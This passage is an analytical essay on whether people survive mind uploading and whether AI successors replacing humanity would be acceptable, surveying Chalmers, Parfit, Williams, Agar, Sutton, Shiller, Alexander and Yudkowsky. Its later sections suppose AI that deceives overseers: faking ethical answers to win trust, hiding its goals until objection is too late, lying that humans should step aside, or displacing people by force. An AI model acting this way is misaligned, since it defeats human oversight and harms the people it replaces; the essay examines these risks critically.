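The patient's report can't settle this, because she would give the same report either way. Nicholas Agar, who rejected radical enhancement, compares her to an Alzheimer's patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. The Alzheimer's patient probably knows about her assistant, but someone whose mind was shrinking during an upload might never find out. People can also be badly mistaken about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, blinded by brain damage, insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there. Chalmers's patient would make no such errors, which makes a hidden loss of experience harder to believe.

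The philosopher John Searle denied that the right organization is enough to produce a mind. He imagined sitting in a room and using an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those passed in. People outside would think the room understood Chinese, but he would understand none of it. He argued that computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them. Chalmers takes the opposite view because nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and nobody has found a difference in principle that would allow neurons but not silicon to produce it.

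Susan Schneider raises a more practical objection in *Artificial You* (2019). The replacement argument applies only to a perfect functional copy, and engineers may never build one. If the technicians who made the first uploads left out a chemical process that turned out to matter, an upload might differ from the original person in ways its friends would not notice, and Chalmers's argument would not show that it was conscious.

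### Dave and his copy

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of you would have the same experiences as you, but you could still die while your twin lived on. Chalmers therefore treats identity as a separate question from consciousness and gives an argument on each side.

The argument against survival starts with a non-destructive upload. Technicians scan Dave's brain without damaging it, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave on the table and DigiDave in the computer.

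1. DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he would not be Dave if the technicians had destroyed it.
3. Therefore Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

Most people would accept the first premise, since BioDave seems entitled to keep Dave's house and friends. The second premise is plausible because exactly the same thing happens in the computer in both cases, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain in another room could turn a copy into Dave.

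Some philosophers reject the second premise. They hold that a person survives as his closest continuer, whoever is most closely related to him afterwards. That is BioDave if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave. The difficulty is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether someone else, BioDave, exists. Rejecting the first premise is no easier. If DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, they must be the same person, even though one may be eating lunch while the other is in a virtual forest.

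The argument for survival starts with a gradual upload, in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months.

1. After each replacement, the patient is the same person as he was just before it.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the patient after month 100 is the original Dave.
3. Therefore Dave survives gradual uploading.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing some particular 1% killed the person. Since surgeons could take smaller steps, she would eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. In that case, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us too.

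She might say instead that Dave survives a little less each month, which seemed right for the woman whose enhancements each preserved 90% of her links to her former self. But Dave keeps all his memories and plans. He loses only his brain's original material, much of which the body replaces over the years anyway.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive the replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over 100 hours or 100 seconds. At the limit, surgeons would replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. A critic can best resist this last step by arguing that the intermediate stages preserve identity. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, it seems to remain the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a new one.

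Gradual uploading still raises the problem of duplicates, though. Suppose the surgeons kept every piece they removed and later reassembled the original brain. Two people would again have a claim to be Dave. If he survives in the computer when the surgeons throw the pieces away, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive there when they keep and reassemble them. Anyone confident that Dave survives gradual uploading therefore has to explain how he could survive alongside another person with a claim to be him.

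Chalmers leaves open whether a person would survive uploading, though his instincts favour survival. He would hesitate before a destructive upload, but he is reasonably confident that people would survive a gradual one, and he would be happy to have it if his biological brain became too slow. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. 38% leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% thought she dies.

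### Parfit on what matters in survival

Chalmers thinks the best reply to the problem of the copy comes from Parfit, who discussed divided brains and teletransporters in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and each half preserves her memories and character. If only one half had worked, left or right, most of us would say she had survived. It seems absurd that she should die because both operations succeeded. But she can't be identical to both resulting people, who might live in different cities and never meet.

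Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, rather than identity. The woman is psychologically connected and continuous with each of the two people. Similarly, Dave could have what matters with both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to DigiDave.

In another of Parfit's examples, a scanner sends a man's blueprint to Mars without destroying his body. The scanner damages his heart, however, and he learns that he will die within days. His replica on Mars will finish his book and look after his children. Parfit held that this man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival.

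If Parfit is right, a person has little reason to fear a destructive upload for her own sake, provided that the copy is accurate and conscious. She would lose her body and her identity, but on his view identity never mattered much in itself. A long gap between the scan and her death would matter more, because the copy would have no memory of that time. If she died four days after the scan, the copy would lack only those days, but if she died twenty years later, it would lack two decades of her life, possibly including all her time with her grandchildren.

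Parfit's view is hard to live by. Suppose a nurse tells BioDave, who is lying on the table, that the scan has worked and that she will now stop his heart, as he agreed. He will lose only ten minutes of memories. He might have looked forward to this for years, but he would probably be terrified, and DigiDave's good health would be little comfort.

### Torture after a change of memories

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, describes the same kind of procedure in two ways and gets opposite results. First he imagines a machine that gives two people, A and B, each other's memories and character. Before they enter, the experimenter says he will later give $100,000 to the person with one of the bodies and torture the person with the other, and asks each to choose selfishly which body's owner should get the money. Suppose A chooses B's old body, and the experimenter agrees. Afterwards,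 the person with that body remembers making this choice and is delighted with it. A seems to have moved to B's body and chosen well. If people go where their memories and character go, an upload could be the person who was scanned.

In the second version, someone tells you that he is going to torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning and everything else. He will also give you false memories, copied from another living person's brain. None of this makes the torture less frightening, and it sounds as though you will also go mad first.

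But A could have heard exactly this description of what would happen to his body. It leaves out only that the other person receives A's memories, and it is hard to see how what happens to someone else could save him from the pain. In this version, A fears what will happen to his body, regardless of who has his memories. If that fear is appropriate, someone whose brain is destroyed in an upload probably dies, however good the copy is.

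Calling the case borderline, with no right answer, does not help much. A person can be partly afraid if she has a one in five chance of being hurt. But if it is indeterminate whether the victim will be her, Williams could not see what she should expect, since no one can half feel a pain. He did not know which choice would be wise, and he found that disturbing.

Williams noticed that the first description, which favours the mind, presents the case from outside, while the second, which favours the body, is about what you can expect to happen to you. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, says that much of the later discussion concerns what to make of this difference. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) returns to Williams's essay to argue that what matters does not require physical continuity.

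The inside view can also suggest that the upload would be you. Suppose someone tells you he will scan your brain tonight and you will wake up inside a computer, where he will make you suffer. Most of us can easily imagine this and would be frightened. But if we can imagine waking up in either place, we can't use imagination to determine which would happen. The example does suggest that people who expect to survive as uploads have something else to fear, since whoever controls the computer would control everything they feel.

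Williams was also less hostile to uploading than his torture case suggests. He thought technicians might store the information from a man's brain in a device, repair or even renew the brain, and then put the information back. He thought it was an exaggeration to insist that the man could not then have his old memories. It is unclear why a new brain of living cells could carry someone's memories if a new brain of silicon could not.

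### A pattern or a particular person

People who want to upload themselves often say that the mind is software. Schneider objects that a program, considered apart from any machine, is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and can't see or feel anything. A particular brain or computer does the thinking, and copying the program does not move the thinker. She adds that people normally follow an unbroken path through space, whereas an upload starts somewhere else and is made of different material. She discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition pays for a scan and an artificial body. Afterwards he is still in the old body, while the copy goes home to live his life.

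Mark Walker defends uploading in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) by distinguishing types from tokens. If you burn your copy of *Middlemarch*, you destroy a token, but the novel, a type, still exists. Walker accepts that an upload is a different token from the original person, but argues that it preserves the type. He thinks type and token are both important to personal identity, and that saving the type may be worth losing the token.

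Walker and Schneider therefore agree that something comes to an end. Whether its loss is worth fearing depends partly on why a person wants to live. If a woman mainly wants her daughter to have a mother and her book to have an author, a good upload gives her both. If she wants to be the one who sees her daughter grow up, the survival of the type may not be enough. If somebody deleted one of two identical uploads of her, the type would survive, but that would probably not reassure the upload facing deletion.

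### Agar's wager

People may be able to make a sensible choice without knowing who is right. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) proposes "Searle's Wager", modelled on Pascal's argument for believing in God.

| | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live, with every enhancement a biological brain can take | You live, with the same enhancements, and have avoided death |
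| **You upload and lose your brain** | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and a machine without a mind has replaced you |

Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% sure that Searle is wrong and computers can think should refuse to upload, because a 20% chance of death is too high when the alternative is so good. He expects medicine to extend life greatly before anyone can upload a mind, since uploading requires a much more complete understanding of the brain. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year's new treatments add more than a year to people's lives. Someone who refused to upload might then live for a thousand years.

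The arithmetic is the same as for Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence. Someone who judges a gamble only by its average outcome and puts the chance of death at 20% should upload if life as an upload would be worth more than 1.25 times the life she would otherwise have. That threshold seems low for a mind millions of times more powerful.

Agar replies that the extra power is worth less to us than it sounds. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy biological life would satisfy most of our present desires, leaving few that only an upload could satisfy. He also objects that uploading, like radical enhancement in general, might stop us caring about the people we now love.

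The table also leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is not you. Suppose you give machine consciousness an 80% chance, and give yourself a 55% chance of surviving if the upload is conscious. The 55% is roughly the share of philosophers who chose survival among those who took a side on the teletransporter. Your overall chance of surviving is then 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, and life as an upload would have to be about 2.3 times as good as the alternative for uploading to be worth the risk. A vote among philosophers is a poor way to find a probability, but the example shows how much the two doubts together lower the chance of survival. A follower of Parfit would reject the calculation, because she would not think that failing to be identical with the upload was like death.

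Neil Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, replies that we can't follow a principle of avoiding any action that might kill us, because too many actions might, including crossing the road to buy lunch. He also thinks that Agar overestimates the danger. According to a commentary published by IEET, Levy remains agnostic about whether people should upload. His first objection is a fair response to some of Agar's wording, which suggests that any doubt is enough. But Agar also says that a tiny chance of death might not be enough, and the chance of dying on the way to lunch is far below 20%.

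Agar concedes, crediting Walker with the point, that the wager fails for people who are dying. If a woman has six months to live and could expect 1,000 years as an upload, the break-even risk is 1 − 0.5/1,000, or 99.95%. Even if she thought the copy would almost certainly not be her, she would have little to lose. If she had technicians preserve her brain after her death for a later upload, she would lose only the money she spent on it. Altman's hope of being uploaded may involve a gamble more like hers than like Agar's. Chalmers suggests that people who preserve their brains should leave instructions for their use. A woman who doubted that a copy would be her could ask to have her own brain revived if that ever became possible.

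A healthy person has good reason to wait to upload, because biological life extension may arrive first and early scans will probably be crude. But waiting would help her less than it does with most new medical procedures, where others can count how many patients die. If a million people upload themselves, the uploads will report that they are conscious, remember their childhoods and feel fine, whether or not the original people survived. Chalmers expects that once our friends and relatives have uploaded gradually, the idea that the procedure killed them will seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what people will believe, but their belief would not be evidence that anyone had survived.

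## The case for welcoming artificial successors

People who upload their minds hope that the being in the computer will be them, or near enough. Successionists ask for less. They think it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place even if none of the new minds had ever been a person. Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. What makes the future worth having is something that need not be human, such as intelligence, consciousness or value in general.
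2. Artificial minds could have as much of it as we do, or far more.
3. If they took our place, therefore, the world would lose nothing that matters, and it might gain a great deal.

How convincing this is depends on what the "something" is. If it is intelligence, machines may well have more of it than we do, but intelligence alone probably doesn't make a future good. Few of us would mind if a program that played perfect chess against itself on an empty planet stopped. If it is consciousness, that seems to matter a great deal, but nobody knows whether machines can feel. If it is value in general, nobody can deny that it matters, but we would need evidence that machines would produce more of it. The argument sounds strongest when someone says that value is what matters and then cites the growing intelligence of machines, but this confuses intelligence with value.

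Some people conclude only that it would be permissible to let artificial successors replace us if the world would lose nothing, while others conclude that we may have a duty to bring the replacement about if the world would gain a lot.

### From Sutton to Shiller

The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: no government or other body speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide on its behalf to stop; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop when machines reach the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings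 will acquire the most resources and power. Sutton counts enhanced humans among the possible successors. He also thinks we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

Google co-founder Larry Page seems more confident that the result will be good, though the evidence is second-hand. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander quotes a press report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if we leave digital minds free.

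Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilizations that capture and use more energy, and that we should help this process along. Alexander quotes an e/acc website that expresses "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

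Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, sets a much higher standard. By a "worthy successor" he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep creating new kinds of value, so an AI would not qualify merely by defeating us.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most explicit moral argument. Shiller argues that if we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including traits that would make their lives better than ours. If so, he concludes, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources.

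Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans whose lives are worth 10 each, or ten billion artificial beings whose lives are worth 30 each. A generation of humans is then worth 100 billion and a generation of artificial beings 300 billion. If the last humans gave up having children, and this reduced the value of their own lives from 10 to 8, they would lose 20 billion once, and the world would gain 200 billion in every later generation.

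The sum is right, but it treats adding a happy being as just as important as improving the life of someone who already exists. Many people reject this. They would think it wrong to make their neighbours miserable so that a larger or happier family could exist instead. The argument also depends on resources being scarce. If the artificial beings could live on energy from other stars, they would have little need for our resources.

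In *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026), Ginevra Davis is more resigned than Shiller. She thinks humans probably can't ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because it will by definition act in ways they can't conceive of. But she does not think it is necessarily bad to prepare the way for someone else, as immigrants arriving at Ellis Island did.

Her comparison leaves out much of what made those immigrants' sacrifice worthwhile. They usually chose to go, they loved the children they went for, and many of them lived to see those children do well. She is also more pessimistic than her reason justifies. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, we might be able to influence what a superintelligence tries to achieve even if we can't foresee what it would do.

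### The 2025 symposium and Musk's bootloader

In 2025 people interested in such ideas began to meet. *Wired* reported on a gathering that Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion in June, where the guests discussed what should come after humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described a symposium held that September. Her definition of successionists, which Torres quotes, adds a moral claim to the forecast. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it would be wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values. Samuel contrasts them with people like Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish.

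Nobody seems to have counted the successionists, and journalists don't always distinguish people who want humanity to end from people who would tolerate it. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on an essay by David A. Price, who calls these people "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline says they hope for this outcome, but Landymore writes only that some of them are "pretty okay with" our being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. Accepting that is bad too, but someone who accepts a risk may still help to reduce it, while someone who hopes for the outcome has no reason to. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such views spread because they make a painful prospect easier to bear, though a comforting view can still be correct.

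Musk is the most powerful person commentators have accused of successionism. They did so because of his post of 5 October 2026 about superintelligence and the "biological bootloader". According to Arena Magazine, he had used the phrase in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he repeated that it looked increasingly likely, but no longer said he hoped otherwise. The 2026 post went further by treating the role as a possible success.

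IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents Musk's bootloader remark as a new version of his old warning and notes that he still talks about AI's dangers. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) is much less charitable. It takes him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way to the stars, and it connects the idea with the vast chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan in Texas. The project's website says "we aspire to be a galactic civilization", and the magazine asks who "we" are. It also asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether successionism was company policy, and got no immediate reply.

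Musk's later remarks make the harshest reading less likely. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not stay in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence, so he hoped AI would be nice to them, perhaps like a friendly assistant or a gardener. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he said on 1 December that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop.

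Together, these statements suggest that Musk expects humans to lose control but hopes that they survive it. That would make him a successionist about who runs the world, though he would still want humans to live in it. But hoping that AI will be nice is not a plan for making it nice, which matters because Musk is building such systems himself.

### What follows if succession is inevitable

Sutton's four reasons support a forecast, but even a certain forecast doesn't show that we should welcome what it predicts. For example, a doctor can be certain that an epidemic will reach a town and still think it will be bad for the people there.

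Sutton's forecast is also open to doubt. Humanity had no single government in 1987 either, but countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and eventually every country joined the treaty. AI is harder to give up because it is far more profitable and useful, so this precedent only shows that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself rule out an agreement on AI. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power. It helps explain why humans dominate chimpanzees, but physicists rarely run countries. Sutton's forecast depends on the gap in intelligence between AI and humans being more like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which it might be if superintelligence arrives.

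Even if some kind of AI will inevitably succeed us, it does not follow that any particular kind will. Children will inevitably take over from their parents, which gives parents more reason to care how they turn out. Sutton could accept this. His advice to think of the machines as offspring makes more sense as a reason to raise them well than as a reason to be pleased with whatever we get.

The argument from thermodynamics is weaker. A galaxy of paperclip factories could use as much energy as a galaxy full of musicians, so even if the universe does tend towards ever greater use of energy, this gives us no reason to prefer the musicians. It is also unclear why a law of nature would need a movement to support it. If the trend will continue whatever we do, e/acc makes no difference, and if we could stop it, we have to decide whether it is good, and we can't settle that with physics.

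Evolution is also an unreliable guide to what is good. Natural selection gave us parental love, but it also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive from the inside. In Moravec's example, placental mammals wiped out most of South America's marsupials, but we need not conclude that this made the continent a better place.

### Whether smarter minds would be kinder

Page's confidence in free digital minds and the hope for moral superiors both make more sense if intelligence tends to make a mind good. It might, if there are moral truths that a clever enough mind would discover and act on. People have sometimes reasoned their way out of cruelty, as when opponents of slavery showed that its defenders' excuses were unsound. A mind that reasoned better than ours might notice wrongs that we still overlook.

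However, knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand his victims' feelings very well and use that knowledge to rob them. An AI might answer every question on an ethics exam correctly because good answers earn its makers' trust. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal, so a superhumanly clever mind could want nothing except paperclips. The opponents of slavery reasoned well, but they already cared about other people.

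Someone who believes that sufficiently intelligent beings will inevitably be moved by moral truth will reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Philosophers have argued about that belief for centuries, and no experiment has settled it. Relying on it would be reckless when we could try to build AI that cares about others from the start. If the belief turns out to be true, we will have lost relatively little by trying.

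Suppose a superintelligence told us that it was morally right to step aside for it. If its reasons were too advanced for us to follow, we could not tell whether it had made a moral discovery, made a mistake or lied. We might trust it more if it had a long record of moral insights that surprised us at first but that we accepted after thinking them through. No AI has such a record yet, and a dishonest AI would have good reason to build one to gain our trust.

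### Alexander's conditions

Alexander would accept some artificial successors. In his optimistic story, AIs and people live together peacefully until AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy. Their art and philosophy are beyond us but are still art and philosophy, and they remember us fondly. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they find robot lovers more fun than real relationships. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip-making AI kills everyone, feels nothing, and erases every record of human history. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two, and he would call it fine or catastrophic depending on which features it shared with each story.

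His first condition is that the successors be conscious. If we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have at least as much of it as we do. But it may come with only a few kinds of processing, and the machines that beat us might not need any of them. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves, which existing AIs lack.

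Chalmers's case for conscious uploads gives little help in judging whether an AI trained from scratch would be conscious, because his argument starts from a conscious brain. Asking the AI wouldn't settle the question either. If it learned to talk from human writing, it could describe a sunset or a toothache as people do, whether or not it had ever felt anything.

Suppose the successors' world would be more than 1.7 times as good as ours if they were conscious, and worthless if they weren't. By the same arithmetic as for Agar's wager, a 60% chance that they were conscious would justify the gamble on average. But if they turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to regret the choice or try again.

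The second condition is that the successors be separate individuals. Current AI seems to do well on this, since companies run millions of instances of the same model at once. But Alexander is not sure that many copies working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. It is less obvious that this condition matters in itself. A single conscious mind that explored the galaxy with delight would surely have some value, though it could not have friends or love anyone else. People who think most of what is good in life happens between people will find the condition more important than those who care mainly about discovery or pleasure.

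The third condition is art, philosophy and curiosity. Some kinds of curiosity are useful for almost any goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make them more efficiently, but it would have no reason to study the history of music. If humans make art mainly to impress one another, AIs with a different sense of themselves as individuals might not make any. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain. Optimizing an AI ruthlessly for one purpose might remove all such by-products.

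Some people hope to avoid these problems by merging with the machines, so that our successors will still be partly us. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. He notes that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects a similar period in which people merged with AIs could outperform either alone, but he thinks it will end before anyone knows how to merge.

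He exaggerates a little when he says that humans have never merged with their tools, since cochlear implants send signals directly to the auditory nerve. But people get those implants to hear, not to outcompete anyone. The chess example shows that merging may not keep humans competitive, though people might still want it for other reasons. Anyone who expects cyborgs to inherit the galaxy has to explain why they would not lose to machines with no human parts.

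### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail, and that sharing most of those values is not enough. He did not mean that the future has to contain only *Homo sapiens*, and Torres counts him among those who want transformed humans to take over.

His best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except the wish to avoid repetition might find the single best experience it can have and repeat it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. Another mind might value the feelings we enjoy but not their connection with the world. It would repeatedly feel as though it had made a great discovery or met the perfect lover, without discovering or loving anything.

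Whether one missing value ruins a future depends on how values combine. Suppose there are ten values, and a future scores between 0 and 1 on each. If its overall score is the average of the ten scores, a future that scores 1 on nine values and 0 on the tenth is still 90% as good as possible. If it is their product, the same future is worth nothing, just as a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach your friend.

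Small errors also matter more if we multiply the scores instead of averaging them. A future that scored 0.9 on all ten values would be worth 90% if we averaged the scores but only about 35% if we multiplied them (0.9^10).

A powerful AI would probably eliminate any human value missing from its goals. If its goals included people's comfort but not their freedom, it would treat any resources used on their freedom as wasted, and would keep reducing their freedom to increase their comfort until they had no freedom left. A weaker or less single-minded system might leave people some freedom because it was unable or not inclined to take it all.

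One possible reply from successionists is that human values differ a great deal between cultures, and we don't regard the lives of ancient Egyptians as worthless. This is true, but the Egyptians had brains like ours. They got bored, loved their children and made jokes, so their values differed from ours much less than a machine's might.

A better reply is that today's AI systems learn from human writing, which contains examples of nearly everything people care about. When Yudkowsky wrote, it was natural to imagine programmers listing values by hand and forgetting one. A language model's training text describes boredom many times. Semana reports that Musk wants people to put fewer dystopian stories online for AI to learn from, so he seems to think that such text also shapes what AI becomes. But a system can describe boredom perfectly without ever being bored, just as a confidence trickster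 can describe honesty without being honest. Learning from our writing makes successors more likely to inherit our values but does not guarantee it.

The third reply is that Yudkowsky measures the future by human standards. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might be delighted by a universe that repeated the same ecstatic moment forever, and would not see boredom as a value. Faggella hopes for kinds of value that humans have never known, and there may well be some. But if a successor's values had nothing in common with ours, we would have no grounds for calling its world better than ours, as the argument for welcoming it requires.

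### The successors we would get

Successionists often describe the best artificial minds anyone could build, but we will get the ones that companies and governments have reasons to build and that then survive competition with one another. A company may want an AI that writes good software, keeps customers paying and stays ahead of its rivals. None of these goals requires the AI to feel anything or to love music. Alexander concludes that an AI he would be comfortable handing the future to will not appear by default.

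A successionist should therefore be in less of a hurry than almost anyone else. Suppose a world of worthy successors would be ten times as good as a human world, and that successors built quickly would have a 20% chance of being worthy and would otherwise create nothing of value. Building them quickly would be worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for keeping the human world, so someone who cared only about averages would choose to build them. But if fifty years of research would raise the chance to 80%, waiting would be worth 8. If humanity also had a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself each year, it would have a 95% chance of surviving all fifty, and waiting would still be worth about 7.6.

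The delay would matter little by comparison, since the successors might flourish for billions of years. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if we care about the total value of the future, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People alive now have a reason to hurry, because a successful superintelligence might save them from ageing. Successionists can't rely much on that reason if they think it hardly matters whether those people are replaced.

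Opponents of a pause might answer that it could last forever, or that a tyranny could use it to take control of the technology. Those dangers are real and would be good reasons to design a pause carefully. They would justify haste only if they reduced the chance of worthy successors by more than the extra research done during the pause increased it.

### Replacement by force

Even if AIs met all of his conditions, Alexander would still feel some resistance to being replaced. He imagines that scientists discover an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. If we could defeat them with a trick, such as a computer virus, he thinks even Page would want us to, because the aliens have no right to take our lives and property, however superior they are. He would be most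 willing to accept AI successors that did not replace us by force.

It can be wrong to bring about a better world. If Shiller's artificial beings would have lives three times as good as ours, replacing us would raise total wellbeing whether we died out slowly or somebody killed us. His argument does not support killing us, because it requires the harm to us to be fairly small. But extinction through childlessness can also involve force. If a government forbade anyone to have children so that AIs could have the planet, it would kill nobody but still do something terrible to people who wanted a family.

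The remaining possibility is replacement by consent. People might come to admire the AIs they know so much that they choose to leave the world to them instead of having children. This would wrong nobody who agreed, provided that the AIs had not manipulated them. But everyone would have to make the same choice, and there is little sign that they would. Torres claims, as a rhetorical figure rather than a survey result, that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose an AI takeover. Even if only one person in a hundred refused, 83 million people would remain and could have children.

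### Conditions on a successor

Successionists can accept nearly all of these objections and keep their view. If unconscious successors would be worthless, or a missing value would ruin the future, they can insist that successors be conscious and that no important value be missing. The objections show ways succession could go wrong, but they don't show that it should never be attempted. Faggella uses the word "worthy" to exclude successors that fail such tests.

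This is a good defence of the view that some possible successors would be worth welcoming, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to welcome the ones now being developed, because nobody knows how to check whether they meet the conditions. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, we can't yet list our own values completely, and a successor could hide what it wanted until it was too late to object. Successionists who say we should not try to align AI with human values make this problem worse, because they give up the main way we might influence whether a successor meets the conditions. Alexander notes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate. A careful successionist and someone who simply wants AI not to kill anyone might therefore support almost the same research for the next few decades.

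A stronger reply is that humans might not meet the conditions either. Our descendants could live under a permanent tyranny or stop caring about art, and in ten thousand years they may seem as strange to us as any machine, so it is unfair to compare the worst artificial future with the best human one. Successionists are right about this, but we can be almost certain that descendants with brains like ours would be conscious, and we can't be as sure about machines. Our descendants could also decide to create artificial successors later, when they knew more, whereas people who had died out could not decide to come back.

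Successionists can also argue that it would be wrong to keep conscious AIs as tools forever. If such AIs exist, that is a serious complaint. Torres quotes a post by Dean Ball of OpenAI saying that Musk has suggested AI models may matter morally for their own sake. But a right to freedom doesn't include a right to replace everyone else, just as freeing slaves doesn't require the rest of a country to die out.

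Holding AI successors to these conditions also makes replacement less likely. An AI that cared about others and respected their rights would not push unwilling humans aside. If it wanted more room, it could use the galaxy's other stars, of which there are over a hundred billion. An AI that would destroy us to take the Sun as well would not meet the conditions, so a worthy successor would probably let us stay.

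## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Suppose we could be sure that our artificial successors would be conscious, kind and happier than we are, and that they would take over without causing anyone pain. Many people would still mind that these successors were not human. A successionist may compare this to objecting to new neighbours only because of the colour of their skin.

### The charge of speciesism

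Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer used it to mean a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them, so a pig's pain is as bad as a child's if both would feel the same amount.

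Equal consideration doesn't mean that every life is equally valuable. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2023), Singer told the economist Tyler Cowen that it is reasonable to think a rich human life contains more happiness than a cow's. But if AIs had richer lives than humans, the same reasoning would make their lives more valuable than ours. Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of 2023 were not sentient and so did not count, but a conscious machine would.

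Larry Page reportedly went further. Elon Musk testified in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). We have only Musk's word for this, and he had a reason to tell the story, since he presented the quarrel as the reason OpenAI exists. The jury rejected his lawsuit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict is not evidence of what Page did or didn't say.

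If Page did say it, Singer's principle of equal consideration does not support him. The principle gives the interests of eight billion people the same weight as comparable interests of AIs, whereas Page seems to give those people's interests none. A person can therefore object to the killing without preferring humans. She could fairly be accused of speciesism only if she would still object when replacement was the better outcome with every interest counted equally.

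### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams admitted to a bias in favor of humans but denied that it is like racism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice".

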